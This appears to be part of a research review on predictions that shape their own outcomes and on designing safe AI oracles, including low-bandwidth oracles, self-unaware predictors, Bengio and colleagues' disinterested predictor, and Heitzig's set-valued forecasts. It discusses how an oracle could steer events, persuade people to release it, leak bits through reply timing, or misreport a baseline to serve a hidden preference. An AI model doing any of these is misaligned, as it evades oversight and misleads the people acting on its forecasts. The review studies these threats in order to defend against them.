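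The definition rules out only effects that would make the answer wrong. A forecast of which town a hurricane will hit meets the definition, even though it may lead residents to evacuate. A forecast of how many people the hurricane will kill may not meet it, because an evacuation would change the number of deaths.

A simpler rule would allow only questions about nature. According to *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026), a review of research on performative prediction, predictions affect outcomes whenever they concern people. The rule would therefore forbid questions about elections, epidemics, markets and traffic, which are often the questions people most want to ask. It is also stricter than necessary, because the share question passes when readers react weakly. Weak reactions leave only one self-consistent forecast, so the predictor can't choose among several.

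Using the weaker rule requires measuring the reaction. One way is to withhold some answers at random, as in an erasure event, and check whether the same answers do best with and without publication. *Performative Learning Theory* (Rodemann, Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues, 2026) uses a measure that doesn't require withholding answers. If a company tests a navigation app on n drivers in San Francisco, and m of them change their route because of its predictions, the response rate is m/n. The company can use this rate as an estimate for the whole Bay Area.

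Suppose a prediction of which road most drivers will take leads 40 of 1,000 drivers in a test group to change their route. If 4 percent of all drivers react, the leading road can lose at most 4 percentage points and another road can gain at most 4, so the prediction still holds if the lead is more than 8 points. This assumes that other drivers react as the test group did. Rodemann and colleagues' guarantees allow for a worse case, in which the predictions are right for the test group but wrong for the wider population. They also find that the more a model's predictions change a population, the less reliably one can learn about that population from a sample.

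### A short list of permitted answers

Armstrong and O'Rourke's second design, the *low-bandwidth oracle*, can choose only from a short list of replies. There are 2^k possible replies of k bits, so if the reply is the oracle's only influence on the world, it can select among at most 2^k courses of events. That limit is two for one bit, 1,024 for ten bits, and 2^16,000 for a page of 2,000 eight-bit characters.

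The cap limits the number of possible outcomes but not how much they differ. In the bank-run example, an oracle that may announce only 10 or 90 percent outputs just one bit, yet that bit determines whether runs are rare or common.

Safety therefore depends on what the list contains. Armstrong and O'Rourke mainly worry about a message that persuades its readers to release the oracle from human control. They suggest listing only replies that people have good reason to consider safe, or estimating the length of the shortest harmful message and permitting only messages shorter than that. If people are unsure of that length, they may have to choose a much smaller list than they would like.

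Using several oracles to get around the limit can produce harmful messages. Suppose people trust messages of up to five bits, but their question has 1,024 possible answers, so they ask one oracle for the first five bits and another for the last five. Each oracle has 32 safe replies, but together they can produce 32 · 32 = 1,024 messages, and nobody has checked the combinations. If both oracles receive their rewards only after people have read the whole message, both can gain from a harmful one.

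The split is safer if people can verify the first half, reward the first oracle and shut it down before they consult the second. The first oracle then has no reason to prepare a harmful message, and the second can choose only among 32 ways to complete a correct first half. If just one of the 1,024 messages is harmful, and all first halves are equally likely to be correct, the second oracle can complete it only one time in 32. The same problem arises when a single oracle answers several questions in a row and cares about its total reward. Armstrong and O'Rourke therefore require each reward to depend only on the current answer.

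Under this restriction, the oracle can't explain its answer or describe a new design. People have to break large questions into small ones and verify each answer separately, which is sometimes expensive. For example, an oracle could pick the most promising of 1,024 research projects with ten bits, but funding only that project would leave nothing to compare it with. Armstrong and O'Rourke suggest also funding a project chosen at random and rewarding the oracle for the difference in quality. The judges should not know which project the oracle picked, because they may favor it.

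Counting the permitted replies is easy, but a reply's timing can also carry information. If readers can distinguish eight arrival times, the oracle can send three extra bits with each reply. Releasing every reply at a preset time prevents this.

### Environments that a forecaster can learn

Loizos Michael (2015), in *Introspective Forecasting*, asked when a forecaster can learn how the world reacts to its announcements. In Michael's model, the forecaster sees the current state s of the world and announces a label l, such as "jam" or "no jam". A *recorder* writes this label into the state, and a fixed law then turns the altered state into the next state. If the forecaster announces l in state s, the next state has the label r_s(l), where r_s is called the response function. The forecast is right if r_s(l) = l, so r_s does for labels what the reaction function f does for probabilities.

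In general, reliable forecasting is impossible. Michael proves that if the announcements of two possible labels leave different traces in even one state, there is a law under which every forecasting rule is always wrong. In the proof, the world always starts in that state, and a jam follows every announcement except "jam".

Michael therefore compares forecasters with the best possible one. Let 1 − α be the probability that a random state has at least one label that would come true if announced. The best rule is right with this probability. A learner succeeds if, with probability at least 1 − δ, it finds a rule that is right with probability at least 1 − α − ε.

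Michael proves that a learner can do this if the class of possible laws is *causally learnable*. This means that an efficient algorithm can observe random states and their successors and, with probability at least 1 − δ, learn to predict the next state with an error rate of at most ε. The algorithm must succeed for every law in the class, every probability distribution over states, and all positive values of ε and δ. The theorem also has six premises:

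- The forecaster observes the current state, which comes from some fixed probability distribution, and doesn't choose it.
- It records exactly one label, using only the chosen recorder, but it can simulate other recordings without affecting the world.
- It observes the entire next state, whatever feature it is trying to predict.
- It looks for self-consistent forecasts to the extent that they exist, with no prior assumptions about how often they do.
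- It knows the recorder and the feature it is predicting, but not the law or the probability distribution.
- Its running time grows at most polynomially with the number of labels, the length of the descriptions of states and laws, 1/ε, 1/δ and 1/(1 − α).

During training, the forecaster announces random labels and observes what follows, much as doctors in a randomized trial assign treatments by chance. It has to experiment because a failed forecast doesn't reveal which forecast would have come true. If it announces "light traffic" and heavy traffic follows, announcing "heavy traffic" might have led to moderate traffic. Once it has learned the law, it works out what would follow each label in a new state and announces the first label on a fixed list that would come true.

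Suppose there are ten labels, 80 percent of states have a self-consistent one, and ε is 5 percent. Michael's method then requires a learned law that is wrong in at most 0.05 · 0.8/10 = 0.4 percent of trials. Each label comes up in a tenth of the trials, so the law can be wrong about one or more labels in at most 4 percent of states. The forecaster is therefore right at least 80 − 4 = 76 percent of the time.

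Michael also proves that learning time grows at least in proportion to the number of labels if the labels have no structure the learner can use. A short list of permitted answers therefore speeds up learning as well as limiting influence.

Causal learnability is not always necessary, because a forecaster can be right without knowing the law if the feature never varies. It becomes necessary when a few predictable features are enough to reconstruct the whole state.

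Random announcements are a serious drawback in practice. A traffic service could perhaps broadcast random forecasts for a few weeks, but no newspaper should announce bank runs at random. If drivers found out about the trials, they might stop responding, and the service would learn how they react to forecasts they don't trust. Michael also assumes that the law is deterministic and that the forecaster sees the complete state, which no one can do for a city. He leaves random laws and noisy or partial observations to future work. Forecasters could check whether the law has stayed the same by continuing a few random trials after training and watching for a rise in the error rate.

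Kirev, Baltadzhiev and Konstantinov (2025), in *PAC Learnability in the Presence of Performativity*, avoid random announcements by assuming more about the reaction. Their learner sees only data from before anyone used its forecasts. If the reaction can be arbitrary, learning is impossible. Kirev and colleagues prove that if the reaction is linear and the learner knows its constants, any class of yes-or-no forecasting rules that is learnable in the ordinary sense is still learnable. For example, if heavy traffic has probability p without a forecast, a linear reaction might change that to 0.4p after a forecast of heavy traffic and 0.9p + 0.1 after a forecast of light traffic. The paper extends the analysis to constants that the learner knows only approximately.

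Like Michael's theorem, this result guarantees only that the learner will do nearly as well as the best available rule. On a road where p is 0.8, a forecast of heavy traffic would be right 32 percent of the time and a forecast of light traffic 18 percent, so even the best forecast would usually be wrong.

### A predictor without a model of itself

A predictor unaware that its outputs affect the world can't plan to exploit those effects. In *The Self-Unaware AI Oracle* (2019), Steven Byrnes proposed building such a predictor. The system would learn by filling in hidden parts of a large dataset, and its model of the world would give the system itself no special status. The system might learn from the news that researchers were running an oracle on a supercomputer in Mexico, but it would not identify itself as that oracle. Users would ask it for scenarios, such as the most likely way for someone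 to discover a cure for cancer within ten years, and then try the treatment described.

Byrnes thought a system can only steer events if it knows what it is doing and what happens as a result. Hiding the results is difficult because traces of them can appear anywhere in the data. One commenter had worked for a company that removed enough personal details from advertising data to meet the legal standard, but could still narrow down a customer's identity to about three people. Byrnes preferred to keep the system from knowing what it was doing, and saw this as a problem of hardware and software design.

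Byrnes first gave Solomonoff induction as an example of a self-unaware system but later withdrew the example. The predictor's model of the world is in the programs it favors, and it isn't obvious that those programs lack a model of the predictor. No program can compute M exactly, but one could still contain a rough description of M and its effects.

Another commenter thought that a self-unaware oracle would probably be safe, but that nobody knew how to build one or tell in advance whether a system was self-unaware. Later evidence supports this doubt. In *Looking Inward*, Binder, Chua and colleagues (2025) report that language models can learn facts about themselves by introspection, so developers can't assume that a system trained to predict text lacks such knowledge.

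The restriction may also make predictions worse. In *Self-Supervised Learning and AGI Safety*, written a few weeks after the original proposal, Byrnes noted that it seems useful for a system to know how it came to believe something. Byrnes now considered self-unawareness unnecessary and proposed instead that developers choose all the training data in advance, stop the learning before anyone asks a question, and ask only about worlds without advanced AI.

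Byrnes had hoped that developers could verify self-unawareness formally, by marking some variables as knowledge of the world and others as self-knowledge and proving that the two never mix. Byrnes's *Self-supervised learning & manipulative predictions* describes a simpler test. Suppose a system recommends a material for solar cells, and its operators then train it on articles about that material, with a new-file marker between the recommendation and the articles. If the system has not learned to connect its recommendations with the articles that follow, it should give articles about pyrite no higher probability after the marker when it has just recommended pyrite than when it has recommended something else.

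This test can detect a connection the system has learned from experience, but may miss one it could work out from general knowledge about how people use AI. Byrnes considered it impossible to remove all such knowledge from the data, and had found no way to define self-unawareness precisely or to monitor a system closely enough to delete the connection whenever it appeared.

### Belief in a forecaster that is always right

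A predictor that doesn't recognize itself may still believe that accurate forecasters exist. John_Maxwell argues in *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies Aren’t Always About Self-Awareness* that this belief can be enough to make the predictor search for self-fulfilling answers.

Suppose a predictor is estimating the chance of a jam on the bridge, and it predicts that drivers will hear a forecast from a traffic service whose probabilities have always been accurate. It might start by assuming an announcement of 80 percent. The probability of a jam would then be 32 percent, which doesn't fit the service's record, so the predictor revises the assumed announcement. Repeated revisions lead to 50 percent, which a service would also reach by correcting its forecast every day, but the predictor makes them all in a single calculation, before any driver has heard a forecast. In the bank-run example, the same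 process would end at 10 or 90 percent, depending on the first guess.

The predictor may be the traffic service, but the argument doesn't require this. Two predictors, each with information about the other but none about itself, could produce the same result.

When a commenter asked for details, John_Maxwell became less sure that this would always happen. A predictor might revise its story of the future step by step, keeping only changes that make the story more plausible. Changing the announcement to fit the events might make the events less plausible, so the revisions could stop before reaching a self-consistent story. But self-consistent stories would still be among the most plausible ones, so a thorough search would tend to find them. The argument therefore applies to predictors that search for a coherent story. It doesn't show that every predictor does so, or that a predictor would prefer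 one self-consistent answer over another because of its effects.

John_Maxwell proposes asking the predictor what would happen if people ignored it and every other highly accurate predictor. The predictor then doesn't have to guess any announcement, but this replaces the restriction on its self-knowledge with a restriction on the questions people can ask it.

A lack of self-knowledge doesn't prevent steering through selection either. In the crowdfunding example, the developers chose the predictor that always announced 80 percent, although it contained no model of anything.

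It can even cause errors. In *Thoughts on safety in predictive learning* (2021), Byrnes imagines people who secretly read a system's expectations about share prices. They buy the shares it expects to rise, which pushes up the prices, and ignore those it expects to fall. Expectations of a rise therefore tend to come true, while expectations of a fall often fail. The system gradually stops predicting falls, and because it has no information about the purchases, it attributes the rises to the shares themselves.

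Byrnes suggests that people either leave the system's expectations alone until it has finished learning, avoid acting on them in ways that affect its data, or tell it what they read and did. With the last option, the system can learn that prices rose because people acted on its expectations, but it also gains the knowledge that a self-unaware oracle is supposed to lack.

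## Publishing forecasts without letting the predictor choose among outcomes

Suppose a founder asks a predictor how likely a new company is to succeed. Investors will also read the answer, and a confident forecast will bring in money and effort. In this example from Heitzig, forecasts of 10, 80 and 90 percent would each be accurate if announced. Two proposals from 2026 allow for the forecast's effect on the company but are designed to keep the predictor from choosing what that effect will be.

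In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Yoshua Bengio and fifteen colleagues propose training the predictor without any feedback about what its forecasts cause, and leaving the choice among self-consistent forecasts to a separate program that people can inspect. Heitzig would have the predictor answer with a set of probabilities that a rule determines in advance.

### Training on a fixed dataset

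Bengio and colleagues propose a predictor that estimates how likely a statement is to be true, given other statements. Its training target is a Bayesian posterior, much as in universal induction. The hypotheses are causal models written as programs, and shorter programs can get more weight. At least one model must be correct, which is a version of the grain of truth condition. Each record in the data is marked as either a direct observation or someone's claim, so the predictor can learn from the fact that a person wrote a statement without treating the statement as true or imitating the person's goals.

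Developers fix the dataset before training. They may not reward, rank or select a predictor because of what its answers cause. This rules out training a predictor on how its own published forecasts turned out, or choosing among saved versions by their errors after deployment. If developers later observe what followed a forecast, they may add it to the dataset as an ordinary record and train a new predictor on the larger dataset.

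Bengio and colleagues also define this *consequence-invariant training* mathematically. If two predictors differ only by a swap of possible futures that changes neither the past nor any prior probability, training must treat them alike.

In one example, a marker moves along a number line, one step left or right at a time. Any published probability of a step to the right becomes the true probability if it is between 25 and 75 percent, so a predictor could push the marker either way while its forecasts stay correct. To push it toward position 5 from both 3 and −3, the predictor would have to forecast more than 50 percent at both positions. But reflecting the number line around 0 swaps equally likely futures, so a predictor that respects this symmetry and forecasts 70 percent at 3 must forecast 30 percent at −3. It therefore can't steer toward 5 from both positions. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge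 that it could still steer toward 0, because the reflection leaves 0 in place.

They prove that the exact posterior has all such symmetries. A partly trained predictor can lack them just because its errors are asymmetric, so they impose the requirement on the training process rather than on every predictor it produces.

### Published answers as interventions

During training, the predictor also learns to answer questions such as "How likely is the company to succeed if the system publishes 80 percent?" It treats the published number as an intervention, so the number can change the probabilities it assigns to future events but not to past ones. For example, it doesn't treat a published 90 percent as evidence that the founder already had good investors.

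The causal models receive the published number as an input, just as AIXI's hypotheses receive actions. This avoids one of M's difficulties, because the models don't have to compute what the predictor will publish. They only have to describe how the world responds to each number, so the posterior is well defined even if no forecast would come true.

Training with stop-gradients, which Treutlein and colleagues analyzed, leads a predictor to a single fixed point. The predictor here learns the whole reaction function f, so it doesn't have to converge to one fixed point during training.

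That requires evidence about how readers respond. Bengio and colleagues assume that every future event follows a mechanism that already operated in the past, and they suggest staging small situations in which a forecast affects its own outcome and adding the results to the data. The assumption and the added data may not be enough if investors come to trust the system far more than they have trusted any earlier forecaster.

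### A separate program picks the forecast

An outside program, called the scaffold, decides what to publish. It looks for numbers q that the predictor would still endorse after taking their publication into account:

q = the predictor's probability of the event if the system publishes q

This is the condition f(q) = q, with the predictor's estimate in place of the true reaction function. For the new company, the scaffold would find 10, 80 and 90 percent. It would then choose among them by explicit criteria that people can audit, such as accuracy on the fixed dataset or a lower predicted probability of some specified harm. It would publish 90 percent if the harm is the company's failure, but might publish 10 percent if the harm is investors losing more than a certain sum.

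In an earlier paper from the same research program, Fornasiere and colleagues suggested choosing a forecast by a rule that ignores consequences, such as picking the one that commits least about the future. If that means the fixed point closest to 50 percent, the choice is 80 percent, which is unstable. This choice still affects the outcome, since the company's chance of success is eight times as high as it would be after a forecast of 10 percent.

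Before the system publishes a forecast, a guardrail compares the predicted probability of harm if it publishes with the probability if it publishes nothing. The comparison uses log-odds, the natural logarithm of p/(1 − p). If publishing would raise the probability of harm from 1 to 3 percent, the log-odds would rise by about 1.1, so with a threshold of 1 the system would withhold the forecast.

If no self-consistent forecast exists, the scaffold can publish the number closest to being self-consistent, but that number can have bad effects. In the pandemic example from *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions*, the government acts only if the forecast probability of many infections is above 50 percent. A forecast of 50 percent leads to many infections and is off by 50 points, while a forecast of 51 percent prevents them and is off by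 51. A scaffold that minimizes error would therefore publish 50 percent, and the epidemic would spread.

The guardrail wouldn't stop this if the government would also do nothing without a forecast, because publishing the forecast would then cause no more harm than withholding it. Bengio and colleagues note that their framework assumes withholding an answer is the cautious option. The people who write the criteria could allow a slightly larger error in exchange for fewer infections, but they would be making a decision about public health.

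### The probability of training a dangerous predictor

Even without feedback about consequences, training could produce a predictor that steers events by accident. Bengio and colleagues derive a bound on the probability of this. They call a predictor dangerous if deploying it behind the guardrail would raise the log-odds of a chosen harm by more than a set limit, compared with never publishing anything. They then group predictors by training loss, which measures how far their answers are from the posterior. At every step of training,

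probability of a dangerous predictor ≤ C · R

- R is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any group when networks have random initial parameters.
- C is the largest factor by which training multiplies the share within a group.

If R were one in a billion and C were 1,000, the probability would be at most one in a million. The bound holds because the share in every group is at most C · R, so the average over all groups is too. Showing that R and C are small is harder.

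For R, Bengio and colleagues argue that the harms they have in mind require many coordinated mistakes. In their example, a predictor that screens a mental-health chatbot's messages would have to misjudge 100 dangerous messages to each of 100 users to cause such harm. If 1 percent of predictors made each mistake, and the mistakes were independent, the fraction of predictors that made all 10,000 would be 10^(−20,000).

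The number is only an illustration, and the theorem doesn't assume that the mistakes are independent. But the size of R depends heavily on whether they are. For example, all 10,000 mistakes could come from a single false belief about what is harmful to people, and the share of dangerous predictors might then be close to 1 percent.

For C, they argue that consequence-invariant training contains no signal favoring dangerous predictors. Training could still favor them if being dangerous happened to correlate with something training does respond to, such as the shape of the loss near a predictor.

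No one can directly compute either number. Researchers could refute a claim that R is small by finding many dangerous predictors with similar losses, but failing to find them would not confirm it. Sampling randomly initialized networks won't help much with R, because the groups with low loss matter most and random networks almost never predict well. The safety argument also assumes that the exact posterior would be safe behind the guardrail. Many forecasts that each pass the guardrail could together cause greater harm.

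LawZero, the nonprofit where Bengio is scientific director, presents the result in its announcement *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) as a formal case that rests on assumptions, not as an absolute guarantee. The case covers hidden goals in only one predictor at a time, and it does not cover deliberate misuse or isolated honest mistakes.

### Objections to the disinterested predictor

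Bengio and colleagues argue that influencing the world can't reduce the loss on a fixed dataset. This is their reply to the common worry that any capable system trained to reduce its errors will learn to make the world more predictable. The reply depends on developers following the rule from one training run to the next. A company that kept whichever design had given the most accurate published forecasts would bring back the incentive to steer outcomes.

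The network may also contain information that its outputs don't reveal. In the proposed design, a second component suggests plain-language statements that might explain a forecast, and the predictor estimates their probabilities too. A network with a hidden goal would have to keep its errors consistent across many such statements, and training penalizes those errors. Bengio and colleagues concede that this solves only part of the problem, because a network may encode beliefs that it can't express in words.

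Exact Bayesian inference is also impossible in practice. They answer that approximation makes the predictor less accurate but does not reward it for steering outcomes, and that the scaffold can withhold answers when the uncertainty is large.

Some critics doubt that a purely predictive system could compete with systems that act. Bengio and colleagues respond that the scaffold can search databases, run code and use other tools. The whole system may then pursue goals even if the predictor has none, but those goals are written in a program that people can read.

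### Why a single number forces a choice

Heitzig shares the aim but wants a rule that leaves the system less to decide. Publishing any of the three forecasts, 10, 80 or 90 percent, settles something about the company that the founder's question left open. If the system has any discretion over which one to publish, it could learn to favor certain outcomes. The answer should still describe the world in which people have read it, unlike a counterfactual forecast.

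The system therefore publishes a set C of probabilities. The reaction function now applies to sets, so f(C) is the probability of the event after people read C. The empty set ∅ stands for a refusal to answer, and f(∅) is the baseline.

Requiring only that f(C) be in C does not determine which set to publish. The sets {0.1} and {0.9} both pass this test, and neither contains a smaller set that passes, so someone would still have to choose between them. The full range from 0 to 1 always passes but gives no information. The test also does not account for readers who focus on part of the answer, such as its most hopeful value.

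Heitzig instead calls C *strongly self-consistent* if

C = { f(C′) : C′ ⊆ C }

The right side is the set of all probabilities that can result when people narrow the answer C to a subset C′ and act on it. C contains exactly these probabilities. Since the empty set is a subset of every set, C always includes the baseline.

### The smallest consistent set

Let F(C) be the right side of this equation. A larger set has more parts, so enlarging C never removes anything from F(C), however irregular f is. By the Knaster–Tarski theorem, there is a smallest set that F leaves unchanged.

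To find the smallest strongly self-consistent set, consider every set C for which F(C) lies inside C. The full range from 0 to 1 is one of them. Let M be the set of values that they all share. M lies inside each C, so F(M) lies inside F(C), and therefore inside C. Since F(M) lies inside every C, it lies inside M. Then F(F(M)) lies inside F(M), so F(M) is one of the sets C and contains M. M and F(M) are therefore equal. Every other strongly self-consistent set is also one of the sets C, so it contains M.

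Unlike Brouwer's theorem, this argument works without continuity, and it singles out one set.

Suppose the baseline is 0.2 and readers respond to the largest value they see:

f(∅) = 0.2 and f(C) = 0.2 + 0.5 · (largest value in C)

Applying F repeatedly, starting with the empty set, gives

∅ → {0.2} → {0.2, 0.3} → {0.2, 0.3, 0.35} → ...

The next values are 0.375 and 0.3875, and the list approaches 0.4 without reaching it. But readers who read the entire infinite list would respond to its upper limit, and the event would then have probability 0.4. The answer must therefore also include 0.4.

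An infinite list is awkward to publish, so Heitzig suggests allowing only intervals and filling the gaps at each step. The smallest consistent interval runs from 0.2 to 0.4. If the system rounds endpoints outward to two decimals, the upper end rises from 0.20 through 0.30, 0.35, 0.38 and 0.39 to 0.40, where the calculation stops.

People can't make this interval wrong by narrowing it. If they settle on 0.25, the event has probability 0.325, which is still inside the interval. But the interval now contains some probabilities that can't occur, such as 0.25, because refusing to answer leads to 0.2 and every other reading leads to a probability between 0.3 and 0.4.

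Heitzig proves a general version for continuous reactions under two conditions. A higher single forecast must never make the event less likely, and a range must never produce a response that falls outside those to its individual values. The interval then runs from the baseline to the fixed point reached by starting at the baseline and repeatedly correcting the forecast. In the bank-run example, a baseline of 50 percent gives an interval of 10 to 50 percent.

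### Including every self-consistent value

The smallest set can leave out single forecasts that would come true if published. Heitzig therefore offers a variant, the smallest strongly self-consistent set that contains the baseline and every self-consistent single forecast. The argument that this set exists is much the same. If p is in C and f({p}) = p, then p is also in F(C), so applying F never removes these forecasts.

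The two rules can give very different answers. In Heitzig's detailed version of the company example, the baseline chance of success is 40 percent. A wide range unsettles the founder and pulls the chance back toward that baseline. The smallest set covers roughly 10 to 26 percent, plus scattered values up to 40 percent. It leaves out 80 and 90 percent because corrections that start at 40 percent lead down to 10 percent. The variant covers everything from 10 to 90 percent.

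The formula gives the company about a 41 percent chance of success after the wider answer and about 22 percent after the narrower one. The choice of rule thus nearly doubles the company's chance of success, even though the predictor has no discretion under either rule. Heitzig leaves open which rule is better.

### What a set tells its readers

In the example with the interval from 0.2 to 0.4, the only self-consistent single forecast is 0.4, so the predictor would have had no choice to make if it had published one number. Publishing the interval also leads to a probability of exactly 0.4, because readers respond to its upper end. The interval's width therefore reflects the different ways people might read the answer, not uncertainty about what will happen.

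The drawback is greater when forecasts tend to be self-defeating. Suppose drivers in the bridge example respond to the middle of an announced interval. The smallest consistent interval then runs from 32 to 80 percent, although a forecast of 50 percent would be exactly right. After the interval is broadcast, the bridge jams on about 46 percent of evenings.

In the pandemic example, no single number is right, but a consistent set exists. If the government responds to the middle of the interval and does nothing without a forecast, the smallest consistent interval runs from 0 to 100 percent. Since its middle isn't above 50 percent, the government does nothing and infections rise. Without the restriction to intervals, the set would contain only 0 and 100 percent, which is more informative because it shows that the outcome depends entirely on the response.

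Wide answers may also be unavoidable when the predictor has to learn from data how outcomes react to its predictions. Mahrous and Di Pietro (2026), in *Conformal Prediction at Performative Equilibrium*, study sets of possible outcomes rather than sets of probabilities. The set should contain the actual outcome with a chosen frequency, such as 90 percent, once retraining has reached a stable predictor. If the data can shift at least as fast as the predictor changes, no method with limited data can both guarantee that frequency in every such environment and always exclude some outcomes.

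Their proof compares two worlds. In one, the event is always slightly more likely than the forecast, for example by 0.1 percentage points, and in the other it is less likely by the same amount. The two worlds produce almost the same data, but the stable forecast is 99.9 percent in the first and 0.1 percent in the second. With weaker reactions, the guarantee is possible but requires more data than it would without feedback. Mahrous and Di Pietro estimate that it takes about four times as much at half the critical strength and about 100 times as much at nine tenths.

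Heitzig's construction assumes a known reaction function that covers sets as well as single numbers. With whole percentages, there are 101 single forecasts but 5,151 intervals. An outcome follows only the answer that the system publishes, and Heitzig lists estimating the reactions to the other answers as an open problem.

People may also respond to a range differently than they would to any single number in it. An investor might accept a known 30 percent chance of success but refuse a chance "between 10 and 90 percent". A consistent set still exists in such cases, but it need not run from the baseline to a fixed point. The definition also assumes that all readers adopt the same part of the answer, whereas some investors may look at the top of the range and others at the bottom.

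### Where the remaining choice lies

Heitzig presents the set-valued rule as a possible criterion for the scaffold that Bengio and colleagues describe. In both designs, a network estimates how the world would respond to each possible answer, and a separate procedure picks the answer without sending a training signal back to the network.

The designs differ in when people make the choice and what they may consider. The criteria in Bengio and colleagues' design can take harm into account, so the scaffold could select a forecast that prevents a bank run over one that causes it. This gives considerable power to whoever writes the criteria. Auditors can check how that person used it, but the choice still won't be neutral.

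Heitzig's rule depends only on which sets contain which others. Before anyone asks a question, people choose the permitted form of answers and whether to publish the smallest set or the variant. The rule can't favor a good outcome, and it can't avoid a bad one unless a guardrail checks the answer afterwards.

The rule also depends on the estimated baseline. Suppose investors respond to an interval as they would to its midpoint. If the company's baseline were 79 percent, just below the unstable fixed point, the smallest interval would run from 10 to 79 percent, and the company would succeed about 35 percent of the time. With a baseline of 81 percent, the interval would run from 81 to 90 percent, and the company would succeed about 86 percent of the time.

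A two-point error in estimating the baseline could therefore determine the company's future. Even without choosing the answer, a network that had acquired a preference could exploit this by slightly misreporting what would happen if the system published nothing. Heitzig's rule does not prevent such misreporting, so it still needs a predictor whose training gives it no reason to do it.
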